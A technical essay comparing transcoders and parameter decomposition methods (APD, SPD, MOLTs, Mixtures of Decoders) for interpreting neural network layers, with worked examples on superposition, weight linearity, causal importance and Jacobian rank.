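| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 24,576 | 768 | 32 | 3% |

Mathematicians call such evenly spread sets of directions tight frames, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes superposition as closely connected to frame theory. Even if the spread is uneven, the excess still averages n/d over any d perpendicular directions.

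The last row uses the width of the GPT-2 small transcoders described earlier. Heimersheim also cites these transcoders as a case where the pieces would sum to far more than the original weights. He warns that the analogy is loose, because a transcoder adds its own nonlinearities and is not designed to preserve how the layer computes its output. The factor of 32 therefore shows how much the two kinds of piece would differ if a layer simply passed on 24,576 evenly spread features, and is not a measurement of any real transcoder.

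### Superposition on one side of the matrix

SPD's success on the toy model of superposition doesn't contradict this, because the matrix that maps that model's five features into two dimensions has five inputs, one per feature. Its read directions are five perpendicular axes in five dimensions, and only its write directions overlap, so n/d is 1 and the split by columns is exact. Bushnaq and colleagues got equally clean results with 40 features in 10 dimensions, where the recovered columns had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the true ones and were on average 1% too long.

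The read directions don't have to be perpendicular to each other. If the features are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), we can choose a read direction for each feature that is perpendicular to all the other features. For features at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), the read directions are (1, −0.58) and (0, 1.15). Neither points exactly along its own feature, and both get longer as the features get closer together. The features can't be linearly independent if there are more of them than dimensions.

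The toy model also uses the transpose of its matrix to turn the two dimensions back into five outputs. In this step, the read directions overlap and the write directions are separate. When only feature 1 is present, the pieces for its neighbours in the pentagon still read 0.31, but each piece writes to its own output, where a negative bias and a ReLU remove the false reading. So the split is again exact, and we can remove the unneeded pieces without changing the result.

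Heimersheim finds these successes unconvincing because they cover only the easy case, in which every weight belongs to a single piece. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) makes the same criticism. The features in the toy model overlap but the circuits do not, and if circuits had to have perpendicular parameter vectors, that would limit how many a real network could hold. The paper proposes a harder test that keeps the architecture and input data but trains the network to output weighted sums of the features, with coefficients drawn at random between 0 and 3. The circuits for different features then share weights.

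### Whether 5I is one mechanism or three

One reply to Heimersheim's example is that 5I should not be split by feature, because "multiply by five" completely describes what it does to every vector. APD would treat the matrix as a single component, and Heimersheim agrees with that.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested a very similar case in 2025 by inserting an identity matrix between the two halves of the toy model. APD had failed on this model. With five features in two dimensions, SPD found five subcomponents for the first matrix and two for the identity. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, it found the expected 40 and 10. The identity's subcomponents should be necessary on almost every input, so they amount to one mechanism of rank 2 or rank 10.

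A transcoder trained on the same identity matrix would have no such stopping point. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, we could keep adding latents that respond to ever narrower ranges of input, and each one could improve the balance of accuracy and sparsity. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, Goodfire's account of its researchers' SPD method, describes the same tendency in sparse autoencoders, which yield more and finer features as they grow instead of converging on one set.

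In an online discussion with one of the SPD paper's authors, a critic argued that if a network rotates a plane that holds five features, the informative description is five maps, one from each feature's old direction to its new one. The author disagreed because the network applies the same rotation to everything in the plane, so a split by feature would be worthwhile only if the network went on to compute something different with each feature. On this view, the transcoder's latents show which features pass through the matrix 5I, while the subcomponents show what the matrix does to them.

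Bushnaq has offered a second reply, based on description length. If a plane contained a vast number of feature directions, listing a piece for each would take far more information than the four numbers in the matrix. A matrix of realistic size, 768 by 768, has about 590,000 entries, while 24,576 rank-one pieces of that size take about 37.7 million numbers, 64 times as many.

This reply depends on counting the length of the whole list. The description length that Bushnaq and colleagues use to group subcomponents counts only what each input requires. It omits the list because they consider a one-off addition negligible over a large dataset. With α = 10, as in the earlier grouping example, one of three feature pieces has a description length of 1.6 + 10 = 11.6 per input, while the whole of 5I as one group of two subcomponents has a length of 20. The split by feature is shorter by that measure,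 but the requirement that the pieces sum to the weights and remain harmless when unneeded rules it out.

### Circuits in superposition

5I is a special case because it writes each feature back along the direction it was read from. An MLP layer's input matrix writes to neurons instead, and theories of how networks could compute in superposition predict that the pieces there do sum to the weights. In a framework by Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel, a network contains more circuits than neurons, and the circuits' weights sum to the network's. These circuits interfere with one another, but each still has its own vector in parameter space. SPD's author said in the same discussion that he had tried and failed to construct a general framework in which the weights don't sum this way.

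For example, suppose a layer the size of those in GPT-2 small has 24,576 features with random directions in 768 dimensions, and its input matrix sends each feature to a random set of 6 of the 3,072 neurons. We build the matrix by adding one rank-one piece per feature, which reads the feature's direction and writes 1 to each of its neurons. The pieces sum exactly to the matrix because we built it from them.

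Each neuron belongs to 48 sets on average. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.036, positive or negative. When one feature is present, a neuron outside its set receives interference of about √48 × 0.036 = 0.25, while a neuron in the set receives about 1 ± 0.25. With a threshold of 0.75, about five of the six neurons in the set would be active, along with about four of the other 3,066.

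Over all the neurons together, the interference is √32 times as long as the signal. But each neuron receives only a little of it, and its signs are random because the write directions are unrelated to the read directions. In 5I, every overlap appears once in reading and again in writing, so its sign always cancels. Whether feature pieces can sum to the weights therefore depends on where the matrix writes and what nonlinearity follows, as well as on superposition.

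*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies a related task in which a layer receives many true-or-false features in superposition and must compute, for every pair, whether both are true. It gives a construction that computes many more of these pairwise results than the layer has neurons, and proves that randomly initialised networks are very likely to do the same.

Whether trained networks work this way is much less certain. The network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs in which SPD found 100 input-matrix subcomponents was meant to be an example, but Bhagat and colleagues later found that it probably does not compute in superposition. Its residual connection had the same effect as mixing the inputs into one another's targets, which explained why it did better than a network that handled only half of the inputs.

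Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained the network to compute ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, each nonzero 2% of the time. When they trained it on the squared error, the network learned half of the functions perfectly and ignored the others. It learned all 100 about equally well when they instead used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. Its loss was then about 28 times lower than that of a network computing only half of the functions.

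Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how the network does this. Each input drives its own set of five to seven neurons, with weights of about 0.34, and has slightly negative weights to the rest. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. The output matrix is nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, and the pseudoinverse is the linear map that best undoes the input matrix. When they moved one input's pattern of activations onto another input's neurons (for sets of equal size), the network's strongest output was always the second input's. Given the sets of neurons, a version with three free parameters had only 1.13 times the loss of the trained network.

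This is good evidence that training can produce shared neurons of the kind the theories describe. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the network to test APD and SPD. The network's input matrix has one column per input, so it can be split exactly into 100 pieces, as in the toy model of superposition. The output matrix must read 100 overlapping patterns from 50 neurons, with no nonlinearity after it, so the argument about f_2 and f_3 suggests that it cannot be split by input. Even complete success would leave Heimersheim's original case open, because the inputs to this network are not in superposition.

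### A weaker requirement than weight linearity

Removing a mechanism could correspond to a change in the weights even if the weights for the individual mechanisms do not sum to the network's weights. Heimersheim, who credits Bushnaq with the idea, calls this weaker property mechanistic faithfulness. For a network with mechanisms A, B and C, it requires that some setting of the weights implements each combination someone might keep, such as A and C without B. Weight linearity also requires the weights for all three to equal the sum of the weights for A alone, B alone and C alone.

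A network with three weights shows the difference. It computes y_1 = s a x_1 and y_2 = s b x_2, with a, b and s all equal to 1. Setting b to zero leaves only the first output, and setting a to zero leaves only the second, so we can remove either mechanism by editing the weights. The edited weights (a, b, s) are (1, 0, 1) in the first case and (0, 1, 1) in the second. They sum to (1, 1, 2), which doubles both outputs. For the pieces to sum to the original weights (1, 1, 1), we would have to treat s as a third piece that both outputs require.

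The split of 5I into three features fails even the weaker requirement. Since f_3 = −f_1 − f_2, any matrix that multiplies f_1 and f_2 by 5 also multiplies f_3 by 5, so no edit to the matrix can remove feature 3 without changing the other two. A transcoder with three latents can remove only feature 3, which no edit to the weights can reproduce. Heimersheim suspects that transcoders and similar methods are incompatible with mechanistic faithfulness in general.

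He is unsure whether real networks satisfy weight linearity. Theories of circuits in superposition make him optimistic, but he knows of no trained model shown to work that way. One reason for doubt is that a ReLU neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs, so removing some inputs changes the effect of the rest. The weights would have to be quite special for the pieces to work independently.

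### How many subcomponents a matrix can have

The critic of SPD also argued that the method can never find more useful subcomponents in a matrix than the matrix's larger dimension. For example, if an MLP layer with 100 inputs, 200 neurons and 100 outputs handled 500 concepts at once, SPD could not separate them. The critic later accepted that the limit might hold only for matrices with no nonlinearity after them, but thought this would still be a serious problem for a transformer, because every MLP output matrix writes to the residual stream, which has a direct path to the model's predictions.

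SPD's author replied that nothing in the method imposes such a limit. None of the paper's toy models demonstrated this, but he had decomposed one matrix of a tiny language model and found far more active subcomponents than the larger of the matrix's two dimensions. He called the result very preliminary. For a layer that recognises more word pairs than the residual stream has dimensions, he expected SPD to find one input-matrix subcomponent for each pair. He thought networks would often use the whole output matrix as a single linear map, because reading out each circuit's result separately would add a lot of noise. SPD should then leave that matrix in one piece. He had once assumed the opposite, in a construction that Linda Linsefors later corrected.

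The calculation with sets of six neurons supports him on input matrices, since it fits 24,576 pieces into a matrix whose larger dimension is 3,072. The number of linearly independent pieces cannot exceed the number of entries in the matrix, which is about 2.4 million here.

The results from the four-block language model do not settle the matter. Bushnaq and colleagues gave each MLP input matrix 3,072 subcomponents, equal to its larger dimension, so it could not have exceeded the limit. Each output matrix had 3,584 and could have exceeded it. But after training, the six matrices of the second block had only 848 subcomponents in use in total, and those of the third block had 1,943, too few for any output matrix in either block to pass 3,072. The first and last blocks had 3,709 and 3,472 in use, so an output matrix there could have passed 3,072 only by having more than four-fifths of its block's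 total.

An average of about 415 subcomponents per matrix were in use across the 24 matrices, but a full-rank matrix needs at least 768. If the matrices have full rank, as trained matrices usually do, part of their weights must lie in pieces that the method marks as unnecessary on almost every input. This model therefore shows no sign of the many overlapping pieces that superposition might lead us to expect. The model is also small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, puts the largest parameter decompositions at about 100 million parameters, one to three orders of magnitude below the Gemma 2 models for which transcoders or sparse autoencoders are publicly available.

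A low count can also mean that training has merged pieces that should be separate. In a theoretical construction called ping-pong superposition, 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers only 21 neurons wide, with one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share the same input neurons or the same output neurons, so the sum of each group is also a rank-one matrix. That sum is necessary exactly when one of its eight circuits is. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the penalty on causal importance therefore does not favor 64 pieces over eight, so they added the frequency term to their loss to encourage splitting the sums into separate circuits.

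### When the test of removal is too strict

Feature pieces would fail a sufficiently strict test even where they do sum to the weights. In the example with 24,576 features, suppose only one is present and we may remove any of the other pieces. If we remove those with a negative reading and keep those with a positive one, the interference no longer cancels. A neuron outside the feature's set receives about 0.69 on average, instead of an amount that varies around zero. About a third of all neurons (roughly 1,000) exceed the threshold of 0.75, compared with about nine before. Every piece would then count as necessary on every input, and we could not use the decomposition to tell which features are present.

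The remedy described earlier is to make the optimiser use the same masks for many texts. In the example, removals chosen to harm one feature would be close to random for any other, so the interference would mostly cancel again.

Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the unused circuits are somewhat involved in computing the output, although their involvement matters only for very particular combinations of removals and inputs. A description that leaves these circuits out is therefore mostly but not completely faithful to the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues accept this because the description is much shorter and still predicts almost every case they care about.

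## How the activation function separates the two decompositions

Even if the subcomponents sum to the weights, the layer's output is not the sum of what they would produce separately, because the activation function comes between the two matrices. Each transcoder latent has its own nonlinearity, whereas the subcomponents of an input matrix all feed into the model's neurons, and each neuron applies the activation function to the sum of their contributions.

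Bushnaq and colleagues see this as a strength of their method. A transcoder differs in form from the layer, so researchers who use one need a fairly clear idea in advance of what form the model's computation takes. Otherwise, the transcoder may learn a different structure. A parameter decomposition doesn't require such a guess, but researchers still have to explain the nonlinearity. Two small layers, invented for illustration, show the consequences.

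### One pair of subcomponents, three latents

Suppose three ReLU neurons all read the same direction v, have biases of 0, −1 and −2, and write to the same direction o with weights 1, −2 and 1. If t = v · x, the layer adds o to the residual stream, multiplied by

ReLU(t) − 2 ReLU(t − 1) + ReLU(t − 2)

This function is zero when t is negative, rises to 1 at t = 1, falls back to zero at t = 2 and stays there. It is a hat function, and *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) builds any such function from three ReLU neurons.

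Both weight matrices have rank one. The input matrix is (1, 1, 1) v^T and the output matrix is o (1, −2, 1)^T, so one subcomponent is enough for each. A ReLU transcoder needs three latents, because the function bends at three points and each latent can bend at only one point, where e · x = −b. The three neurons themselves could serve as the latents.

We could also split the input matrix into three subcomponents, one per neuron. The table compares the number of active latents with the number of input-matrix subcomponents whose causal importance is above zero.

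| Range of t | Output along o | Active latents | Important subcomponents, matrix kept whole | Important subcomponents, matrix split by neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | t | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 − t | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Above 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

In the last row (t = 3), the input-matrix subcomponent matters even though the output is zero. Removing it entirely gives the correct output, but halving it has the same effect as moving t to 1.5, where the output is 0.5. We can scale it down safely only to two-thirds, so its causal importance is 0.67. The output-matrix subcomponent has a causal importance of zero, because its weighted sum of the three activations (3, 2 and 1) is zero. With the split by neuron, all three input-matrix subcomponents matter, because changing any one of them makes that sum nonzero.

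The penalty on causal importance therefore favours keeping the matrix whole, and the parameter decomposition uses one piece to describe what the transcoder splits into three latents. All three latents correspond to the same pair of subcomponents, so there is no one-to-one match. Removing a latent can also change the output in a way that removing subcomponents cannot. At t = 1.5, setting the second latent to zero raises the output from 0.5 to 1.5, but scaling the pair of subcomponents cannot raise it above 1.

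The latents need not resemble the neurons either. The same function is equal to

ReLU(−t) − 2 ReLU(1 − t) + ReLU(2 − t)

which gives three latents that read −v instead of v. They are all silent when t is above 2 and all active when t is negative. If t is above 2 on most texts, a sparsity penalty would favour this version, even though its read directions are exactly opposite to those of the neurons. And if t never exceeds 2 in the training data, two latents are enough. *Neural Network Approximation* makes the corresponding point that a hat function needs only two neurons if we look no further than the end of the hat. The transcoder would then be wrong on any later text where t did exceed 2, while the subcomponents would still include the third neuron.

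A real layer could require many more latents. According to *Neural Network Approximation*, a single layer of ReLU neurons that reads one number can approximate functions essentially as well as the set of all piecewise-linear functions with a comparable number of parameters. In a layer with 3,072 ReLU neurons, the output of one pair of subcomponents could bend up to 3,072 times and require as many latents. GELU neurons have no sharp bends, and a finite number of ReLU latents can't copy even one of them exactly. A ReLU latent with the same weights as a GELU neuron differs from it by up to 0.17, when the neuron's input is about 0.75 or −0.75. Subcomponents avoid this error because they feed the model's own GELUs.

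The paper that introduced APD tests it on a hand-built network with many such bends. The network receives a number x between 0 and 5 and four control bits. Each bit switches on a different function of x, made by adding a cosine and a sine with random coefficients, and the network outputs the sum of the active functions. Ten ReLU neurons, usually spread over two MLP layers, approximate each function with straight segments. A ReLU transcoder would need a latent for each bend, or about ten per function, but a parameter decomposition should have one component per function.

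APD roughly did so. Using only the components it selected, it matched the network's output almost perfectly, and most of the weights in each of its four components belonged to a single function. But the components included some weights that the network does not have, and some output weights were in the wrong component. The researchers picked this result from many runs, and small changes in the settings made large differences. They suspect that a hand-built network may be harder for APD than a trained one. The test is easy in one respect, though, because no neuron helps compute more than one function.

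### Pieces that share a neuron

The second invented layer has one neuron that reads two inputs:

ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1)

At (0.8, 0.8) the neuron outputs 0.6. If we keep only the part of the weights that reads x_1, the neuron receives 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and outputs zero. The same happens if we keep only the part that reads x_2.

Heimersheim's doubt about weight linearity concerns cases like this. For x_1, the neuron's threshold is 1 − x_2, which is 0.2 when x_2 is 0.8. Removing the part that reads x_2 raises the threshold to 1, so the part that reads x_1 no longer has the same effect. Causal importance correctly marks both parts as necessary at (0.8, 0.8), but it doesn't explain what they do together.

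There is also no obvious way to divide the 0.6 between the two parts. Removing either one lowers the output by 0.6, so the two effects add up to 1.2, twice the output. Bushnaq and colleagues use a different measure in their attribution graphs for subcomponents. They take the source's dot product with its input, then multiply it by the slope of the target with respect to that dot product and by the source's causal importance. Here the slope and both causal importances are 1, so each part receives 0.8. A neuron that computes ReLU(x_1 + x_2), without the bias, would give the same two attributions at this input, but its output would be 1.6, and either part alone would produce 0.8.

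Bushnaq and colleagues describe their explanations of the model's behaviour as incomplete because nobody could calculate the model's output from their graphs without running the model. The graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given text, but not the function that connects them. Slopes can also be misleading, as with APD's gradients. For example, when an attention head gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change in its scores has almost no effect, so the slope underestimates the effect of removing the source.

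A transcoder can reproduce the neuron with a single latent that reads the direction (1, 1) and has a bias of −1. It can't do so with one set of latents for x_1 and another for x_2, because their combined output would have the form p(x_1) + q(x_2). Any function of this form has the same total over (0.8, 0.8) and (0, 0) as over (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8), but the neuron's outputs sum to 0.6 over the first pair and 0 over the second. Some latent must therefore read both inputs, so the transcoder has a separate piece for a combination of properties.

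Latents in an earlier layer can interact too, since several of them may have to be active before a later latent crosses its threshold. But with attention and normalisation held fixed as before, the form of this interaction is known. The contributions and the bias are added, and one ReLU is applied to the sum. By contrast, the subcomponents of an input matrix are connected to those of the output matrix through thousands of neurons, each of which may combine all the input-matrix subcomponents in a different way.

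### How much subcomponents interact in a language model

The problem hardly arises for some matrices, such as an MLP input matrix, which reads the residual stream. The outputs of earlier subcomponents reach it by addition, apart from the normalisation step. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that what its subcomponents read can be described almost entirely as weighted sums of what earlier ones write. The difficult cases are the MLP output matrices, which come after the neurons, and the attention output matrices, which come after the attention heads.

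Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical reason to hope that interactions at the neurons are simpler than they could be. Suppose an MLP layer both looks up the city of the Eiffel Tower and does modular addition on the months of the year. If the two circuits affected each other at the neurons, either could produce wrong answers, so training the model discourages such interactions. Many of the model's subcomponents seem to specialise in very different contexts, and those should mostly not interact. The exceptions would be related subcomponents, such as those for closing brackets, and the few that the model needs at nearly every token, which presumably interact with almost all the others. Bushnaq and colleagues also speculate that their training method selects for weak interactions, because it is hard to make many subcomponents removable if many of them interact.

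The argument concerns interactions between circuits with unrelated functions. It gives no reason to expect simple interactions within a circuit, where combining several properties may be part of the computation, as it is for the neuron with two inputs.

To test this, they estimated the interaction between every two subcomponents of the same input matrix. Let a_c be the strength of subcomponent c at a token, meaning the size of its dot product with the input multiplied by its causal importance, and let U_ic be the weight with which it writes to neuron i. The interaction of c with another subcomponent c′ is

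I(c, c′) = [Σ_i |U_ic| |U_ic′| / Σ_i U_ic²] × [Σ a_c a_c′ / Σ a_c²]

where the sums in the second bracket run over tokens. The first bracket measures how far the two write to the same neurons, and the second how far they are important at the same tokens. The interaction of a subcomponent with itself is always 1.

For example, suppose c writes with weight 1 to four neurons, c′ writes with weight 1 to two, and they share one neuron. Subcomponent c is important at 100 tokens and c′ at 20 of those, always with a strength of 1. Then I(c, c′) is 1/4 × 20/100 = 0.05, and I(c′, c) is 1/2 × 20/20 = 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues made the measure asymmetric on purpose, because a strong subcomponent may determine how the neurons respond to a weak one, but not vice versa.

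In the model's first block, most values were much smaller than 1, but quite a few were large. Many of the large values were between subcomponents that the grouping procedure had already put into the same component, and many others involved a small set of subcomponents that interact with nearly all the rest. The second block had particularly many interactions, which Bushnaq and colleagues take as a further sign that something may have gone wrong with its decomposition. That block also has the fewest subcomponents in use, and each may perform several functions and so overlap with more of the others.

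These results are encouraging but weak. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and point out that it doesn't capture how much an interaction affects the model's output. It can also indicate an interaction where there is none. If we change the neuron with two inputs to ReLU(x_1 + x_2 + 5), the measure gives the same values as before, but for ordinary inputs the neuron is always on and the two parts add. It can miss an interaction too, because twenty subcomponents whose individual interactions with c measure as small could together push a neuron across its threshold.

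### The rank gap

Sharing neurons also lets the original layer have a higher-rank Jacobian than a sparse transcoder can. The layer's Jacobian is constant across all inputs that activate the same set of ReLU neurons, and its rank can be as high as the number of active neurons or the width of the residual stream, whichever is smaller. With 1,000 active neurons and a 768-dimensional stream, we would normally expect a rank of 768.

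A transcoder's Jacobian is also fixed for each set of active latents, but each active latent adds only a rank-one matrix, so the Jacobian's rank is at most L0, the number of active latents. With 32 active latents, small changes to the input can therefore change the output in at most 32 independent directions. If the layer's matrix had 768 equally large singular values, the best rank-32 matrix would have a cosine similarity of only √(32/768), or 0.20, with it. Singular values in a trained layer are unequal, so a transcoder can do better, but it can't match a full-rank matrix exactly.

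Measuring only the accuracy of the output can miss the limit. Suppose that within some region a layer multiplies two-dimensional inputs by 5, and a transcoder has one active latent there, with encoder vector (0.5, 0.5) and decoder vector (5, 5). At x = (1, 1) both give (5, 5). If the input moves to (1.1, 0.9), the layer gives (5.5, 4.5), but the transcoder still gives (5, 5) because its latent's activation is 1 at both inputs.

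In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) describe the same limit in terms of outputs. When K latents are active, the output (apart from a constant) must lie in the K-dimensional space spanned by those latents' write directions. The researchers suggest that this makes it hard for a transcoder to be accurate at the low values of K that are best for interpretation, and they cite a similar speculation in an earlier transcoder paper.

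The limit on rank also applies to a parameter decomposition if we keep only the important subcomponents. The model of Bushnaq and colleagues has eight or nine of these per matrix on average, and the rank of the map through an MLP layer can't exceed the number kept in either of its matrices. But the other subcomponents are still in the model and still affect the layer's output. Calling them unimportant means only that the final prediction doesn't depend on them, which the loss measurements showed to be approximately true. Much of the layer's rank may therefore matter little for next-token prediction, and a transcoder is at a disadvantage because it must predict the layer's whole output, which a parameter decomposition doesn't have to do.

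### Skip transcoders

The simplest way to raise a transcoder's rank is to add a linear path that is always on. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) calls the result a skip transcoder:

ŷ = W_dec TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + W_skip x + b_dec

The Jacobian is now W_skip plus the sum over active latents, so it can have full rank however few latents are active. Both W_skip and W_dec start at zero and b_dec starts at the layer's average output, so the network predicts a constant when training begins. The paper compares skip transcoders with ordinary ones and with sparse autoencoders on Pythia 160M, using the first 8 billion tokens of that model's training text, and also trains skip transcoders on Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. It reports that the linear path helped transcoders imitate the layer more accurately without lowering the latents' interpretability scores.

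W_skip is the same on every input, whereas the layer's own matrix changes from region to region. The latents must supply the difference, and they can still add at most L0 to the rank. The paper also leaves the linear path uninterpreted, though it suggests an SVD as one possible approach, so part of the layer's computation remains unexplained for now.

The linear path also changes which latents are useful. Given input z, a ReLU neuron outputs ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). If the neuron is active on 90% of inputs, the transcoder can compute z with W_skip and use a latent to add ReLU(−z) on the remaining 10%, which is much sparser than copying the neuron. This latent has the neuron's write direction but the opposite read direction, and it is active exactly when the neuron is not. A comparison that looks for latents resembling neurons or subcomponents would miss it, even though the latent and the linear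 path together reproduce the neuron exactly.

The missing rank may have little effect on the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski added similar terms to their sparsified MLP layers, first a linear path from the layer's input and then also a rank-one term for each active neuron. On Gemma 3 4B, these additions brought the layer's output closer to the original but did not improve the model's predictions. This agrees with the evidence from parameter decomposition that much of the rank has little influence on the next token, although it concerns neurons rather than latents.

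### Mixtures of linear transforms

A more thorough change is to give every piece a matrix of its own. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace the MLP layer with a sum of the form

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

They call this a MOLT. Each transform t has a read direction e_t and a threshold b_t, which determine, through the activation function φ, when and how strongly the transform is active. An active transform multiplies the input by U_t V_t, a low-rank matrix, usually of rank greater than one. In the example region where the layer multiplies by 5, one active transform could provide the whole matrix, and so respond correctly to the change from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9).

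They tried this because transcoders break computations into very small parts. The addition latents mentioned earlier, such as the one for "6 + 9", together form a lookup table. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do the arithmetic. A lookup table may give the right answers, but it misses this structure and needs a very large number of latents.

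Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For every transform of rank 512, the best mixture they found had two of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32, so each rank had the same total number of parameters. At the same L0 and parameter count, MOLTs had much lower error than transcoders. The smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation, the largest of which had about 10 million latents.

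Lindsey and colleagues compared Jacobians on a different, 18-layer model. At equal L0, the cosine similarity with the original layer's Jacobian was substantially higher for MOLTs than for transcoders. This similarity fell as the transcoders grew but was more stable for MOLTs. They attribute the advantage to rank, since a MOLT's Jacobian can have a rank far above its L0. But rank can't be the only factor. The limit on the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian depends on the number of active latents, not the total number, so this limit doesn't explain why larger transcoders did worse.

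The comparison at equal L0 also favours MOLTs. A transform of rank 32 counts as one active piece, but it contains as many write directions as 32 latents. Ten active transforms therefore contain at least as many write directions as 320 latents, so an interpreter has more to explain on each input, even if the two networks have the same total number of parameters.

It was about as easy to tell when a transform is active as when a latent is, but harder to tell what the transform does. Lindsey and colleagues found one transform of high rank that is active on full stops and another that is active on Spanish text. A transform has no single write direction, so to study its effect they trained sparse autoencoders before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of features each transform connects most strongly. These pairs made little sense, probably because of interference. Attribution graphs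 for particular prompts worked better, though some of their transforms seemed redundant. For instance, a feature for France activated a feature for Paris through a transform that was itself about France. Lindsey and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary.

Oldfield and colleagues independently developed a similar design, the Mixture of Decoders, which keeps a hidden layer like the original one. This layer has as many units as the MLP layer has neurons, and all of them may be active at once. The design also has a large set of output matrices, called experts, of which only K are active on any input. For GPT-2 small there are 21,490 experts. Storing a separate 3,072-by-768 matrix for each would take about 51 billion numbers, so the experts share one matrix, and each expert only rescales that matrix's 768 output coordinates. If none of the scaling factors is zero, every expert has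 the same rank as the shared matrix. The whole network has 37.7 million parameters, the same as a transcoder with 24,576 latents.

This more economical design varies a layer's output matrix by stretching it along the residual stream's arbitrary axes, but there is no obvious reason why the useful variations should take that form. Lindsey and colleagues' design avoids this restriction. They suspect that their low-rank transforms have narrower and more interpretable roles, but say that comparing the two will take more work.

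Mixtures of Decoders still performed well. Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 sparse layers for GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Llama 3.2 3B, on 480 million tokens each. At equal sparsity, Mixtures of Decoders worsened the models' next-token predictions less than transcoders or skip transcoders did. They were also competitive on 34 tests of whether the experts correspond to recognisable properties and can steer the model's output. Versions that used the same type of activation function as the original layer (GELU or gated hidden units) were much more accurate than versions with ReLU.

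MOLTs and Mixtures of Decoders differ in how they can produce the hat function from the start of the section. A MOLT transform has only one threshold, so with a ReLU as φ, at least three transforms would be needed to produce the three bends. A linear path doesn't help because it has no bends. A single expert in a Mixture of Decoders with ReLU hidden units could produce the whole hat, as a pair of subcomponents does, because three hidden units would produce the bends and the expert would only combine them. But those hidden units are newly trained and need not match the model's neurons, and the experts don't have to sum to the model's output matrix.

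## How the two notions of sparsity separate them

Transcoders and parameter decompositions both aim to have only a few pieces active on any input, but they define "active" differently. A latent is active when its dot product with the layer's input exceeds its threshold (or, under TopK, when that dot product is among the k largest). A subcomponent is active when its causal importance is above zero. A separate network computes this value from the inputs to every decomposed matrix in the model, as a prediction of how the whole model would behave without the subcomponent.

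### A strong response and a needed one

For subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues also use a second measure, which is closer to a latent's activation. They call it the subcomponent activation:

‖U‖ (V · x)

Apart from its sign, a subcomponent's activation, ‖U‖(V · x), is the length of the vector that the subcomponent adds to its matrix's output. In the earlier example with V = (1, 2), U = (3, 1) and x = (2, 1), the dot product is 4 and the length of U is 3.16, so the activation is 12.6, the length of the output (12, 4). The factor ‖U‖ is needed because doubling V and halving U doubles V · x but leaves the subcomponent unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that in a network with superposition, more subcomponents will respond to an input than will matter for it.

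Suppose a latent and a subcomponent have the same read and write directions, as they could if the transcoder imitated a single matrix. The latent's threshold is 0.5. Only one later ReLU neuron reads what they write, and it adds this to its input from the rest of the model.

| Text | Dot product | Sent by the rest of the model | Neuron's output | Output without the subcomponent | Latent | Causal importance |
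|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | Active | 1 |
| B | 3 | −10 | 0 | 0 | Active | 0 |
| C | −3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | Silent | 1 |
| D | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | Silent | 1 |

Texts A and B have the same dot product, but on B the neuron stays off whether we keep the subcomponent, remove it or scale it down. The latent is still active on B, because a transcoder has to predict everything the layer writes, including parts that nothing later uses. On C, the latent is inactive because the dot product is negative, and the transcoder would need another latent with both directions reversed. On D, the response is too weak to activate the latent, but the neuron still passes it on. A trained decomposition might mark the subcomponent as unimportant on D, since a small change in the output may add less to the loss than the penalty on causal importance would.

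The four-block language model has a case like Text C. The subcomponent that Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote to change the model's emoticons has a negative dot product on the tokens where it matters. The sign is arbitrary, but a latent that used the same read direction without reversing it would be inactive on those tokens.

Causal importance can also depend on text that comes later. When the model predicts the closing angle bracket after "<u, v", it uses information that a subcomponent of an attention layer extracted at the opening bracket, three tokens earlier. Whether we can remove that subcomponent at the opening bracket depends on whether a later prediction needs this information. A latent's activation at the opening bracket can't depend on later text, because the model computes it only from the text up to that point.

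On text B, the subcomponent is the better guide to the model's behaviour, because an interpreter who sees an active latent still has to find out whether anything uses it. However, checking whether a latent is active takes only one dot product, whereas causal importance is estimated by a large network. The latent is also better for finding out what information a layer makes available, whether or not the model uses it. Bushnaq and colleagues give both measures to the language model that labels their subcomponents. They tell it to rely mainly on causal importance and to treat tokens with a strong response but little importance as background.

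### Why transcoders split latents

A wider transcoder often replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation that splits into latents for question marks, full stops and commas. Each is easy to interpret, but no latent represents punctuation in general any more, even though the model may use that concept. The paper also cites a finding that when a sparse autoencoder doubles in width, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent anything new. The rest represent much the same concepts as before, but more sparsely.

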